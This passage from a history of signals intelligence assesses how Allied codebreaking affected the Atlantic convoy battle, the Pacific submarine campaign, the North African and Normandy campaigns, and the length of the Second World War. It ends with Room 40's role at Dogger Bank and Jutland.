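On the 15th, however, U-553 met the convoy by chance while heading to a position Dönitz had assigned only hours earlier. It called in other U-boats, and SC.48 lost nine ships. Even an accurate chart could not prevent such encounters, and the charts were often out of date. Beesly thought information more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background.

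### What evasion saved in 1941

Hinsley gives the best-known estimate of what evasive routeing achieved: it saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, in the second half of 1941. U-boats sank 282,000 tons a month in the four months to the end of June and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. Had losses continued at the earlier rate, the Allies would have lost another 972,000 tons over those six months (162,000 × 6). Hinsley's figure is higher because it allows for an increase in the number of U-boats at sea.

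Hinsley does not state the size of the allowance, but one can calculate it. A saving of 1.5 million tons over six months is 250,000 tons a month. Adding the 120,000 tons that U-boats did sink each month gives an expected monthly loss of 370,000 tons, about 31 per cent above the spring figure. *Start of Wolf Packs*, a chapter from a history of anti-submarine warfare, reports that the average number of U-boats at sea in the Atlantic doubled, from about 18 in April to about 36 in August. The table shows how much the estimated saving depends on the assumed effect of the extra U-boats.

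| Assumption about losses without decrypts | Expected monthly loss | Saving over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in spring | 282,000 tons | 0.97 million tons |
| 31 per cent higher, as Hinsley's total implies | 370,000 tons | 1.5 million tons |
| Doubled, in line with the U-boats at sea | 564,000 tons | 2.7 million tons |

Hinsley's figure is therefore fairly cautious. Doubling the expected losses would be too much, since the spring average already includes part of the increase and the Germans were short of experienced commanders. But all three rows are based on the assumption that codebreaking caused the whole fall in losses. During 1941 the Allies also began to escort convoys all the way across the ocean. In November, when losses fell to 62,000 tons, the Germans had temporarily withdrawn their U-boats from the North Atlantic. Hinsley attributes the withdrawal partly to Ultra, because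 the sinking of Axis supply ships in the Mediterranean had drawn U-boats there.

Rohwer's evidence on how often U-boats found convoys is a more direct test of evasive routeing. From June to August 1941, when Bletchley was reading the U-boats' messages without delay, U-boats intercepted only 4 per cent of convoys on the North Atlantic route. The share rose to 18 per cent later in the year, when decrypts came slightly late. In the second half of 1942, when Bletchley had no decrypts of the Atlantic U-boats' messages, it was 34 per cent, although only a few more U-boats were on the route than a year earlier.

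Oehlen notes that monthly merchant ship losses did not fall dramatically when the British first broke the cipher, and suggests that they needed time to learn how to use the decrypts. This is compatible with Hinsley's averages, but it makes the figure of 1.5 million tons look less certain than the fact that evasion worked.

### The blackout of 1942

On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic adopted a new Enigma key, which the British called Shark, and Bletchley could not read it for ten months. Codebreakers could still follow U-boats in and out of port by reading their escorts' messages. Once the U-boats were at sea, Winn and Knowles had to rely on sightings and on direction finding, which locates a transmitter by comparing the bearings of its signal from several stations.

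The blackout explains only part of the steep rise in shipping losses. *The Battle of the Atlantic* (Keegan, 2007), an extract from *Intelligence in War*, lists 129 ships sunk in June, 136 in July and 117 in August. Until July, most U-boats were hunting alone off the Americas, where they needed few orders by radio, and the United States had been slow to form convoys. Bletchley could have done little for ships sailing alone along that coast even if it had been reading Shark.

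The blackout mattered much more once the U-boats returned to the convoy routes that summer, but it was still not the only cause. U-boats had begun to carry Metox, a receiver that detected Allied radar, so they could dive before an aircraft reached them. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* reports that U-boat messages from November and December 1942 were full of radar warnings.

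Bletchley broke Shark in mid-December 1942. In January 1943 an average of about 40 U-boats operated on the North Atlantic routes, far more than in the previous autumn. They sighted only 20 per cent of convoys, and only 4 per cent of convoys suffered heavy losses.

### German codebreakers read the convoy orders

Allied headquarters also had to send convoys their new courses by radio, and the German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading many of these messages. It had broken Naval Cypher No. 3, which the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. Keegan writes that by December 1942 it was reading 80 per cent of the messages. British precautions stopped it from reading them in the middle of that month, but by February 1943 it could read them again. It sometimes read an order to a convoy 10 or 20 hours before the convoy carried it out.

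Such early decrypts were rare. Rohwer estimates that only 6 to 10 per cent of German decrypts arrived in time for operational use. A few were enough to spoil an evasion, as they did for convoy ON.166 in February 1943. On the 18th the B-Dienst supplied the convoy's position, and Dönitz ordered U-boats to form a long line across its path. Bletchley read this order on the 19th, and the Allies sent the convoy south to pass the end of the line. The same day the B-Dienst obtained a new position that showed the convoy going south-west, so Dönitz added four U-boats at the southern end. Bletchley read that order on the 20th, but U-604 found the convoy before it received its next change of course. Over six days the U-boats sank 15 ships and lost two of their own.

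The Germans also read some of the Allies' daily estimates of U-boat positions. The estimates drew on Ultra, so they could have shown Dönitz that Enigma was insecure, but German experts kept finding other explanations.

The Allies realized before the Germans did that the enemy was reading their messages. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreakers, describes German rules that forbade messages from mentioning codebreaking as a source. The Germans did not always follow these rules, and U-boat messages decrypted at Bletchley revealed that the German navy's B-Dienst was reading Allied convoy messages. The British introduced a new cipher in June 1943, and after that the B-Dienst read little of value about convoys. Ultra therefore helped the Allies protect their own communications.

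This contest complicates Rohwer's comparison. In the summer of 1941 the B-Dienst could read Allied messages only after a long delay, but in late 1942 it was near its best. The rise from 4 to 34 per cent of convoys intercepted therefore reflects German codebreaking success as well as Bletchley's blackout. The second half of 1942 is a fair guide to Ultra's value, because an estimate of that value should remove Ultra but leave the B-Dienst at work. If neither side had been able to read the other's messages, convoys would probably have done better than they did in those months.

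### Why evasion stopped working in 1943

By the first half of March 1943 about 60 U-boats were operating on the North Atlantic convoy routes, too many for convoys to avoid. If U-boats wait 20 miles apart, ten of them form a line about 200 miles long, and a convoy heading for the middle at 8 knots can get clear by steaming parallel to the line for half a day. A line of 60 would be 1,200 miles long, and the same detour would take three days, by which time the line may have moved.

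A change in the German cipher system also interrupted the decrypts for about ten days in March. In the first 20 days of that month, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. Rohwer thinks another month or two of such losses might have brought down the convoy system.

From the end of March the escorts went on the attack. Long-range aircraft now covered the middle of the ocean, which had been out of range. Escorts had better radar and their own direction finders, and groups of warships with small aircraft carriers hunted the packs. Sinkings in convoy quickly fell by two-thirds, and in May Dönitz withdrew the U-boats from the North Atlantic. Hinsley credits evasive routeing entirely to Ultra but treats Ultra as only one of several causes of this victory. With Ultra, the Allies could identify which convoys were in danger and send aircraft and warships to them.

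Oehlen tried to measure what the decrypts contributed from December 1942 to the end of the war by matching 43,272 decrypted messages with the records of individual U-boats. The study compared boats whose positions the Allies had just read with others on patrol at the same time. On an average day a U-boat sank 0.0089 merchant ships. After a decrypt revealed a boat's position, that figure fell by 0.0072, or about 80 per cent, for at least five days. Decrypts that gave no position had almost no effect on sinkings, so the information in the messages probably mattered more than the fact that a U-boat had used its radio.

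German procedure also created something close to an experiment. Operators changed part of the Enigma settings only every second day, so on even dates codebreakers had less to solve and finished about eight hours sooner on average. U-boats hit 23 per cent fewer Allied ships on even dates than on odd ones.

Oehlen estimated that decrypts saved about 322 ships by multiplying the daily effect by six days and by the 7,443 times that decrypts revealed a position (0.0072 × 6 × 7,443). A simulation added 99 ships that U-boats would have sunk if decrypts had not helped the Allies destroy those U-boats first. U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in this period. On this estimate, they would have sunk 1,022 without the decrypts, which therefore prevented about 40 per cent of the losses. A rougher method, comparing German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones around December 1942, gave 32 per cent. The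 40 per cent figure assumes that the Allies would have sent the same convoys along the same routes without decrypts, so it indicates only the scale of the effect.

The Allies made much less use of decrypts to sink U-boats, destroying about one extra boat for every 90 position reports they read. Many reports came too late and some attacks failed, but the need for secrecy also limited attacks, because aircraft arriving at a remote meeting place look more suspicious than a convoy that never appears. Knowles recalled an American attack on a refuelling rendezvous in the South Atlantic that sank a supply submarine and two other U-boats. Winn's comment to the Americans was "Too true to be good". The captain of a boat that escaped questioned the security of German communications, but headquarters trusted the cipher.

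### Could the Allies have won without Ultra?

Keegan sets Hinsley's claims against figures compiled by the American historian Clay Blair. Of 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, many of them counted several times, U-boats sank only 272, or 0.6 per cent. Keegan concludes that the Allies could have won the battle without the codebreakers, though they helped greatly. The naval historian W. J. R. Gardner reached a similar view in a 1999 book. *Derek Law's Bibliography* summarises the book as treating Ultra as a "useful and very occasionally crucial tool" in a complicated campaign. Bell (2001), in *Decoding History*, a review of Gardner's book, says that writers often inflated Ultra's importance after its existence became public in 1974.

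Blair's percentage usefully corrects the idea that U-boats sank most of what crossed the Atlantic. But the Allies were reading Enigma for much of the war, so the figure cannot show what losses would have been without it. It also leaves out ships that sailed alone or dropped out of convoys, and as an average it hides weeks as bad as those of March 1943. Oehlen estimates that a ship in convoy had a 0.95 per cent chance of loss per voyage when the Allies could not read U-boat messages and 0.62 per cent when they could. Other conditions also differed between these periods, but the gap suggests that decrypts made a real difference. The 0.95 per cent figure also supports Blair, since it means that about 99 in 100 ships in convoy arrived even when the Allies could not read the messages.

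The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Rohwer ranks Ultra first among the causes of the victory in May 1943, but thinks the Allies would still have won without it, months or perhaps many months later. Beesly also thought they would have won, but with more lives and ships lost. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, says that nobody would credit Ultra alone with winning the battle. Knowles went further and thought that without Ultra, Germany could have beaten the British into submission.

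Codebreaking sped up the Allied victory in the Atlantic but did not decide it. Most convoys got through even during the blackout, when the Allies could not read U-boat messages, so Britain would not have run short enough of supplies to seek terms. The aircraft, radar and escorts that defeated the U-boats in 1943 would also have arrived without codebreaking. The case for calling it decisive rests on the losses of March 1943, which might have stopped the convoys before those forces were ready if they had continued at the same rate.

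### Finding Japanese convoys

Japan needed merchant ships to bring home oil, iron ore and rubber and to supply garrisons across the Pacific. American submarines had trouble finding them. *Strangling the Empire* (Oleson, 2024) reports that only about a third of the submarines could be on patrol at any time, in an area of eight million square miles. The navy had 53 submarines at the start of 1943, so each boat on patrol had about 450,000 square miles to search, roughly twice the area of France.

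In the spring of 1943 Allied codebreakers mastered the Water Transport Code, used for merchant shipping, and another code for troop convoys. Messages in these codes and in the main naval code, JN-25, gave sailing dates, routes, courses and speeds. If a decrypt gave a convoy's noon position, its course and a speed of 8 knots, the convoy should be 144 miles further along by six the next morning. A submarine 200 miles from that point, moving at 12 knots on the surface, could get there first.

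In *Communication Intelligence against the Japanese in World War II* (1947), Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from February 1943, describes a private telephone line between the submarine operations office and the intelligence centre at Pearl Harbor. Orders went out in a code that only submarines carried. Station HYPO's *Silent Victory Beneath the Waves* (2026) quotes Edwin Layton, who recalled that a submarine sometimes reported a sinking only hours after codebreakers had decrypted the relevant message. At times every submarine on patrol in the central Pacific was busy with an attack based on radio intelligence.

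A former submariner, writing for the Naval Submarine League, complained that commanders were told too little about such things as where enemy air bases were and how close to shore merchant ships sailed.

Decrypts also revealed where the Japanese had laid mines to protect their shipping. American submarines could avoid the minefields. Japanese ships had to avoid them too, so they kept to narrow lanes where they were easier to find.

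### The torpedo problem

For almost two years, the submarines lost many of these opportunities because their main torpedo, the Mark 14, was faulty. Oleson puts its success rate at 20 per cent until late 1943. It ran deeper than its setting, so it could pass under the target. Some torpedoes exploded before reaching the target, and others hit a ship without exploding.

Better intelligence helps less when the weapon is unreliable. Suppose decrypts allow submarines to fire 200 well-aimed torpedoes instead of 100. The extra 100 torpedoes produce 20 more explosions if one in five works, and 60 more if three in five work.

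Codebreaking also helped to expose the fault. The torpedoes had a magnetic exploder, which was supposed to detonate the warhead when it sensed a ship's hull. Lockwood writes that intelligence from many months of Japanese messages showed that the exploder was not working properly. The navy had largely fixed the torpedo's defects by September 1943, several months after the codebreakers mastered the shipping codes.

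Submarines sank 335 merchant ships in 1943, up from 229 in 1942, and sank 21 tankers in the first five months of 1944. Decrypts and better torpedoes explain only part of the increase. The fleet also grew from 53 submarines to 75 during 1943, newer boats carried radar, and the navy shifted its priority from hunting warships to cutting supply lines.

### How much of the sinking was due to codebreaking

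Lockwood wrote that submarines sank more than two-thirds of the Japanese merchant fleet, and that codebreaking led to "probably" half of those sinkings. If the ships were of average size, codebreaking contributed to the loss of about a third of the fleet. Both of Lockwood's figures need caution, since Station HYPO notes that a later official review significantly reduced the submarine force's wartime figures. If submarines sank only half of the fleet, codebreaking contributed to the loss of about a quarter of it.

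Lockwood's estimate of half is an educated guess, because regulations required the navy to destroy the messages needed for a count. He was also urging the navy not to cut its codebreaking service in peacetime. As further evidence, the memorandum says that sinkings rose and fell almost exactly with the volume of intelligence. But this could happen even if decrypts didn't help, since more ships at sea would mean both more messages and more targets. Code changes are a better test, because they cut off the intelligence while the ships kept sailing. Lockwood says that submarines keenly missed the intelligence at those times, but gives no figures.

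Even if decrypts led to half of the sinkings, they at most doubled the number of ships that submarines sank. The effect was probably smaller, because a captain sent to attack one convoy might otherwise have found another.

More submarines could have made up some of the difference. Oleson reports that by early 1944 American shipyards were building ten a month. At that rate, doubling the fleet of 75 would have taken seven and a half months, plus time to train crews. This is only a rough guide to how long the Americans would have needed to do the same damage without decrypts, because the new submarines would have come too late to replace the sinkings lost in 1943.

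The Pacific campaign was accelerating too. Pearsall, in *The Effects of the World War II Submarine Campaigns*, points out that American submarines sank more ships than Japan could build, so they changed the balance there more than U-boats did in the Atlantic. But the United States was also winning at sea and in the air, and had the shipyards to keep adding submarines. Lockwood claimed only that without codebreaking the campaign would have cost more and taken much longer.

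## How far codebreaking shortened the war in Europe

Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, gave the best-known estimate of how far codebreaking shortened the war in Europe. He told a Cambridge seminar in 1993 that Ultra had shortened it by at least two years and probably four, but by the end of the talk he was saying two years, perhaps three, possibly four. *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* (Langhorne, 2017), a British Academy memoir, reports a lower estimate from him of certainly one year and as much as two. John Ferris, who wrote an authorised history of GCHQ, thinks Ultra probably shortened the war by several months, and MyJoyOnline quotes him calling anything more "unrealistic".

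Hinsley argues that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, setting back the Mediterranean campaign by at least a year. The U-boats would have sunk more ships and slowed the build-up of forces in Britain. The Normandy landing would then have been delayed from June 1944 to 1946. That accounts for two years, and Hinsley reached the higher figures by assuming that the Allies would also have needed longer to fight from the beaches into Germany.

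| Step | What the records show | What Hinsley had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Which decrypts the British commanders had in 1942, and when | That Rommel would have reached Cairo without them |
| The Mediterranean | The Allies finished conquering North Africa in May 1943 | That losing Egypt would have delayed this to at least the summer of 1944 |
| The Atlantic | Convoys avoided U-boats more often when decrypts arrived promptly | How much later the Allies would have beaten the U-boats |
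| Normandy | How accurately the Allies had located the German divisions | That a landing in 1945 would have failed, or that the Allies would have put it off |

### Rommel's supplies

Rommel's army depended on supplies shipped from Italy. In June 1941 Bletchley Park broke the machine cipher that the Italians used for messages about these shipments. Stille (1994) says in *The Influence of British Operational Intelligence on the War at Sea* that the Italians had adopted the machine because the Germans wrongly suspected that their older codes were insecure. From July the British had advance notice of almost every convoy. To hide the source, they arranged for an aircraft or submarine to sight each ship before attacking it. Hinsley says the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25.

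By November 1941 the British were sinking about 60 per cent of the Axis cargo. Bletchley was still reading the cipher in the spring of 1942, but Axis ships crossed almost unhindered because German bombing had neutralised the British base at Malta. In August five merchant ships from a convoy of 13 reached Malta, and the attacks resumed. Hinsley reports that the British sank 33 per cent of the cargo sent in the second half of August, including 41 per cent of the fuel, and 45 per cent of the cargo sent in October.

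Ultra does not deserve the credit for all of this. Hinsley counted sinkings that had nothing to do with signals intelligence or with traffic to Africa, according to O'Hara and Cernuschi in *The Other Ultra* (2013, quoted in Chris Intel Corner's *New article on ULTRA in the Med*, 2013). They add that Italian codebreakers often read low-grade messages from British aircraft in less than an hour, and that the navy could quickly pass on what they learned.

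### The summer of 1942

At the end of May 1942 Rommel attacked the British at Gazala, in Libya, and won. Decrypts had given the British a month's notice of the offensive but no information about his plan, and Bletchley was reading German army messages at least a week late. In the first week of June the average delay fell to 24 hours. The British still lost the port of Tobruk and retreated to El Alamein in Egypt. Hinsley attributes this to the time they needed to learn to use so much intelligence. In July they stopped Rommel at El Alamein. General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, judged that without Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo".

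Auchinleck had used the decrypts and knew how close the fighting had been. But Deutsch, an American historian who otherwise rated Ultra very highly, thought Rommel's resources were so overstretched that he would probably not have reached the Nile delta even if the British had lacked Ultra. Hinsley said in the 1993 talk that Ultra kept Rommel out of Egypt chiefly by cutting off his supplies. That explanation fits Rommel's last offensive, at the end of August, better than the fighting in July, when Malta was still waiting for its convoy. The case that Ultra mattered in July therefore rests mostly on the army messages.

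Rommel had also just lost an excellent source of his own. Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, had been sending Washington detailed radio reports on the British army. An Italian employee of the US embassy in Rome had stolen the code, and the Germans read the reports from January to June 1942.

*The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, by the German signals intelligence officer Wilhelm Flicke, describes how quickly intercepted messages could reach Rommel. At about eight one morning, Fellers reported that British parachutists were going to blow up Rommel's airfields. German codebreakers had deciphered the message by ten, and Rommel had it by half past eleven. The raiders came shortly after midnight and succeeded only at an airfield whose staff had ignored the warning.

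Flicke blamed the loss of this source for the end of Rommel's victories. A CIA editor warns in a note to the account that Flicke exaggerates, and that better evidence points to the German high command's refusal to give Rommel enough tanks and guns. RealClearHistory's *Intelligence Isn't Always Decisive* (2024) makes a rough estimate that three-quarters of the reports reached Rommel in time to be useful. Some were wrong. In the spring of 1942 Fellers underestimated British armour by hundreds of tanks, and F. W. von Mellenthin, one of Rommel's staff officers, admitted that the Germans might not have attacked when they did if they had known the true number. Since the attack succeeded, Rommel may have gained from the mistake. He was also out of radio contact for days at a time, and Ferris concludes that the source did not matter much because Rommel used it badly.

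The reports stopped on 29 June. On 10 July, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, Australian troops overran the company that intercepted British radio messages for Rommel in the field. In about five weeks, the British had begun reading his army's messages within a day, and Rommel had lost two of his best sources. He had also outrun his supplies. Any of these could have decided the fighting in July, and their effects are hard to separate.

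Ultra may also have helped to end the leak. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* begins its account of the leak's discovery with an Enigma message of 24 April 1942, which described British plans and credited a "particularly reliable source". Flicke thought a German radio play about an American attaché in Cairo had revealed the leak. If the Enigma message alerted the British, then without Ultra Rommel might have kept his source, which would make Hinsley's account of Egypt more plausible.

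In the Atlantic, decrypts similarly exposed the B-Dienst's success. In History of War's *What if the Allies Hadn't Cracked the Enigma Code?*, Dermot Turing, a historian and Alan Turing's nephew, says the British would otherwise have gone on believing that their codes were safe. The BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* reports Ferris's view that Germany was ahead in codebreaking early in the war because British communications were so insecure. An estimate of the war without Ultra should therefore allow for German codebreakers doing better for longer, a possibility that Hinsley's chain leaves out.

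### From Egypt to the Channel

Ultra probably kept Rommel out of Egypt, but it is much harder to say how losing Egypt would have affected the war. Hinsley thought Malta would have fallen too. If the Allies had still landed in French North Africa that autumn, they would have faced a longer campaign there, which Hinsley thought would have ruled out the Normandy landings in 1944. But they might instead have given up on the Mediterranean and prepared to cross the Channel at once, as the Americans had always wanted.

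Hinsley thought that even then the Allies would have had to wait until 1946 for the landing, because of the U-boats. His date therefore depends less on Egypt, where the records are good, than on how long the Allies would have taken to defeat the U-boats without Ultra. They did so in May 1943, thirteen months before Normandy. Rohwer thought that without Ultra it would have taken them months longer, perhaps many months. A six-month delay would have left seven months before June 1944 to bring troops and equipment across the ocean, with fewer ships. That might easily have pushed the landing into 1945, but it doesn't explain a delay until 1946.

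Hinsley conceded that the Allies might have been ready by the spring of 1945, especially if they had taken ships from the Pacific. He added the last year of delay by arguing that Germany would by then have finished its coastal defences and brought new U-boats and jet aircraft into service, and would have been bombarding Britain with V-weapons (flying bombs and rockets). The Allies would also have been attacking without Ultra's information about the German army.

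### Normandy and the double agents

Before the landing the Allies put the number of German divisions in the west at 58, and identified and located them correctly with only two exceptions that mattered in the fighting. They knew that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the area around Caen but not its exact position, and Hinsley calls this the decisive reason why the Allies failed to take the city in the first two days. They also did not expect the 352nd Infantry Division on the coast, where it delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. Given the effect of these two errors, the landing might have been disastrous if the Allies had been wrong about many more divisions.

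Without Ultra, however, the Allies would still have had intelligence on German forces in France. Until the end of 1943 the Germans there mostly used land lines, which Bletchley couldn't intercept. Agents, resistance groups, captured documents and aerial photographs supplied the evidence that led the Allies, in January 1944, to double the length of the invasion front. Ultra contributed most after that. In late May it revealed German reinforcements moving into the Cherbourg peninsula, in time for the Allies to change their plans for Utah beach. On 10 June it gave the location of the headquarters controlling the German armoured reserve, and Allied aircraft destroyed the headquarters the same day.

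Ultra also helped the Allies deceive the Germans about where they would land. Hinsley says that Bletchley read the Enigma messages of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, so the British knew about every spy before he arrived. The British caught all the spies and persuaded some to send false reports. These double agents helped convince the Germans that a fictitious American army group was waiting in Britain to cross the Channel at its narrowest point, the Pas de Calais.

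A deceiver normally cannot tell whether the enemy believes a false report or is pretending to. Ultra let the British follow a report after the agent had sent it. If decrypts showed the Abwehr passing it on with approval, and the imaginary army group then appeared in German estimates of Allied strength, the deception was working. If a German officer expressed doubts, the deceivers could answer them in the agent's next message. Bletchley kept charts of what the Germans believed about Allied forces, and counterintelligence officers used them to decide which agents were still safe to use.

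Deutsch thinks the Allies would have had to call off the Normandy landing if the Germans had seen through the deception, because the Germans could then have moved their forces from the Pas de Calais to the beachhead. That seems likely. But the Allies might have risked the deception even if they couldn't check whether the Germans believed it. The Germans had no comparable way to test their agents, and they might have believed the story anyway.

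### When good information was not enough

The defenders of Crete knew the German plan and still lost the island. This was the first time people at Bletchley felt strongly that commanders had wasted their work. Hinsley agreed at the time, but later thought he might have been mistaken.

In September 1944, Allied airborne troops tried to seize a bridge over the Rhine at Arnhem, in the Netherlands, and suffered a heavy defeat. Langhorne blames the commander, Bernard Montgomery, for ignoring warnings that Hitler meant to hold the Scheldt, the estuary leading to the port of Antwerp. Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided both this defeat and their surprise in the Ardennes by considering Ultra more carefully. They had much less complete information about the Ardennes, because Hitler had banned radio use during the preparations.

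Ultra could also mislead people who read it correctly. In the spring of 1941 it accurately recorded the orders Rommel had received, but he disobeyed them and attacked. Churchill read Rommel's complaints about shortages and pressed his own generals to attack before they were ready. Deutsch quotes Rohwer asking why the war lasted so long if the Allies knew everything in advance.

### Testing the estimate

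Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan three months later. When someone in the 1993 audience asked about the bomb, Hinsley said the Allies would quite probably have used it on Germany, but that proper counterfactual history could not really take it into account. Leaving it out weakens the estimate. The Manhattan Project didn't depend on Ultra, so an account that removes only Ultra should still include the bomb. For Ultra to have saved two years, Germany would have had to hold out until May 1947, through 21 months in which the United States could attack it with atomic bombs.

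The atomic bomb might not have ended the war with Germany at once. Japan was close to defeat when the bombs fell, but in Hinsley's account Germany would not have been close to defeat. The United States also had only a handful of bombs. These are good reasons to think the fighting could have gone on into 1946. They are much less convincing as reasons to think it would have lasted until 1947, let alone 1949, the end date implied by the four-year estimate.

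For the war to have lasted until those later dates, the Soviet army would also have had to stop. It had won at Stalingrad and Kursk before the Western Allies landed in France, and it took Berlin in May 1945. Without a landing in 1944, Germany could have sent some of its 58 western divisions east and slowed the Soviet advance. Ultra also helped the Soviets a little. Britain sent them summaries with the source disguised, including the main facts before Kursk, and a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing on decrypts at about the same time. But the Soviets also had air reconnaissance and a large spy network behind German lines.

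Allied production is the main reason to think that Germany would have lost even without codebreaking. Dermot Turing accepts Hinsley's estimate that codebreaking shortened the war by two years, but thinks American industry would have settled the outcome. Production would probably also have shortened the delay in reaching victory without codebreaking. When the British attacked at El Alamein in October 1942, they had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as their opponents, and Hinsley considers this advantage more important to the victory than Ultra.

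Ultra most likely shortened the war in Europe by between several months and a little over a year. Deutsch's claim that victory in the spring of 1945 would have been "unthinkable" without it fits this range, since the claim would be true even if Germany had surrendered that autumn without Ultra. Shortening the war by even six months would have saved a great many lives.

Codebreaking might have been decisive for the peace that followed. If the Western Allies had still been in Britain when the Soviet army crossed Germany, Stalin could have controlled the whole country and perhaps some of its western neighbours. But for this to happen, the Allied landing would have had to be delayed for a long time, and the Soviet army would have had to keep advancing without it.

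## British naval codebreaking and the Zimmermann telegram

Britain had also read German codes in the First World War. Its codebreaking office was called Room 40, after the room it occupied in the Old Admiralty Building in London. The office's most famous success was decoding the Zimmermann telegram, a diplomatic message that became useful only after newspapers had printed it.

Room 40 began with three German naval codebooks obtained without codebreaking. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2022), Australians posing as quarantine inspectors boarded a German merchant ship in August 1914 and caught its captain trying to dispose of the first codebook. The second came from the cruiser *Magdeburg*, which ran aground off Estonia that month. According to HistoryNet, the radio officer took one codebook down to the boiler room, but the crew failed to destroy every copy. The Russians found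 some and gave copy number 151 to the British. It reached Room 40 in October, according to The National Archives' *Signal code book*. A British trawler hauled up the third codebook off the Dutch coast.

The German fleet was weaker than the British and stayed close to its bases, hoping to catch part of the British fleet alone. With the codebooks, the Admiralty could keep its ships in harbour until the Germans prepared to come out. The Germans eventually replaced all three books, but by then Room 40 had enough experience to reconstruct new ones. One new book was much easier to reconstruct because its code groups were in alphabetical order. If codebreakers knew that 3120 meant *Flotte* (fleet) and 3160 meant *Flugzeug* (aircraft), then 3140 had to be a word between them in the dictionary, such as *Flottille*.

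In January 1915 Room 40 decoded German plans for a raid on the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. The Admiralty passed on the warning in good time, and Vice-Admiral David Beatty's five battlecruisers, fast ships with heavy guns and thin armour, surprised a German squadron of three battlecruisers and the older cruiser *Blücher*. The British sank the *Blücher*, but the other three escaped because Beatty's damaged flagship fell behind during the chase and the other captains misunderstood his flag signals and concentrated on the *Blücher*.

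### A true answer before Jutland

On 30 May 1916 Room 40 learned that the German fleet had orders to assemble outside its base that evening. It did not know why, because the signal from the German commander, Vice-Admiral Reinhard Scheer, referred to written instructions. Naval Gazing's *Codebreaking and Jutland* (2022) reports that the Admiralty ordered Admiral John Jellicoe to sail at 5.40 p.m. and his whole fleet was at sea by 10.30, hours before the Germans left.

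The next day Thomas Jackson, the Admiralty's director of operations, asked Room 40 where direction finders placed the call sign DK. The codebreakers correctly answered that it was in Wilhelmshaven, the German base. But Scheer used DK only in harbour and handed it to a shore station whenever he sailed. A 1928 newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past quotes a German officer describing the same swap. Room 40 knew about the swap, but Jackson did not ask what the call sign meant and nobody told him.

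Rear-Admiral Henry Oliver, the chief of the Admiralty War Staff, therefore told Jellicoe that Scheer's flagship was still in port. Jellicoe chose an economical speed and lost daylight he later needed. About three hours after the signal, Beatty met the German battlecruisers, and the main German fleet was close behind them. Jellicoe and Beatty now had good reason to doubt what London told them.

Beatty lost two battlecruisers but drew the Germans towards Jellicoe, who had 28 battleships against Scheer's 16 modern and six obsolete ones. Scheer twice turned away into the mist. By nightfall Jellicoe was between the Germans and their base and planned to finish the battle at dawn. He guessed that they would go home by the southern route, along the Frisian Islands. Scheer instead headed south-east for Horns Reef, off Denmark, and broke through the rear of the British fleet in the dark.

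### Sixteen decrypts in one night

Room 40 was reading Scheer's orders as he did this. The table shows some of the messages listed in *Decryption and Intelligence*, which combines the work of several historians.

| German message | Room 40 had it by | Admiralty sent it to Jellicoe |
|---|---|---|
| Request for airships to scout Horns Reef at dawn | 10.10 p.m. | No |
| Course and speed of the main fleet | 10.10 p.m. | 10.41 p.m. |
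| Destroyers to join the main fleet near Horns Reef by 4 a.m. | 11.15 p.m. | No |
| Position and course of the main fleet at 11 p.m. | 11.50 p.m. | No |
| Position of the head of the fleet at 1 a.m. | 1.25 a.m. | No |
| Position and course of the fleet at 2.30 a.m. | 3.05 a.m. | 3.29 a.m. |

Beesly, the former U-boat tracker, counted 16 useful decrypts that Room 40 sent to the operations staff that night, but the staff passed only three of them to Jellicoe.

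Jellicoe saw the 10.41 signal at around midnight. It gave a course that led to Horns Reef without naming it, and he ignored it. He had just received another decrypt, which placed the rear of the German fleet where his own flagship had been at the time. Room 40 had read that message correctly too, but the German ship that sent it had miscalculated its position by about ten miles.

Historians disagree about why so little reached him. The traditional explanation is incompetence. The Military Intelligence Museum's *1916* notes that Oliver had to approve everything that left Room 40, and Naval Gazing suggests that he probably went for a nap and left Jackson in charge. Jackson had visited Room 40 only twice before that day, once to complain about the sharp edge of a box.

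In a 2008 article, Jason Hines put more weight on secrecy. Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland* (2019), by a retired American intelligence analyst, sets out the argument. The Admiralty disguised decrypts as direction-finding reports, because direction finding was not secret. The staff could not disguise the request for airships this way, so they withheld it. Jellicoe distrusted direction finding, so he also distrusted the disguised reports. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* gives a more favourable summary of Hines's conclusion, which is that distribution was faulty but the system did work.

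Secrecy explains why Jellicoe was not sent some messages better than it explains why he distrusted the one he received. The 10.41 signal said that the German fleet had been "ordered home", which direction finding could not have revealed. Jellicoe also knew about the codebreaking, and two months earlier he had asked for a special cipher for such reports because he feared the Germans would find out how much the British knew. A simpler explanation for his distrust is that he had received two misleading reports that day. The request for airships could have overcome this distrust because it named Horns Reef, and Jellicoe later said that he would have had little or no doubt if he had seen all the messages.

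The other dispute is about what Jellicoe would have gained from a battle at dawn. According to the Wavell Room article, the Germans would probably have lost at least two or three battlecruisers and six old battleships. Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, thinks it far from certain which side would have suffered more, and doubts that the strategic result would have been much different. British ships were prone to blowing up, and three battlecruisers had already done so. But four of the five German battlecruisers were already badly damaged, and Jellicoe's battleships had thicker armour than the ships that exploded, so the Germans would probably have come off worse.

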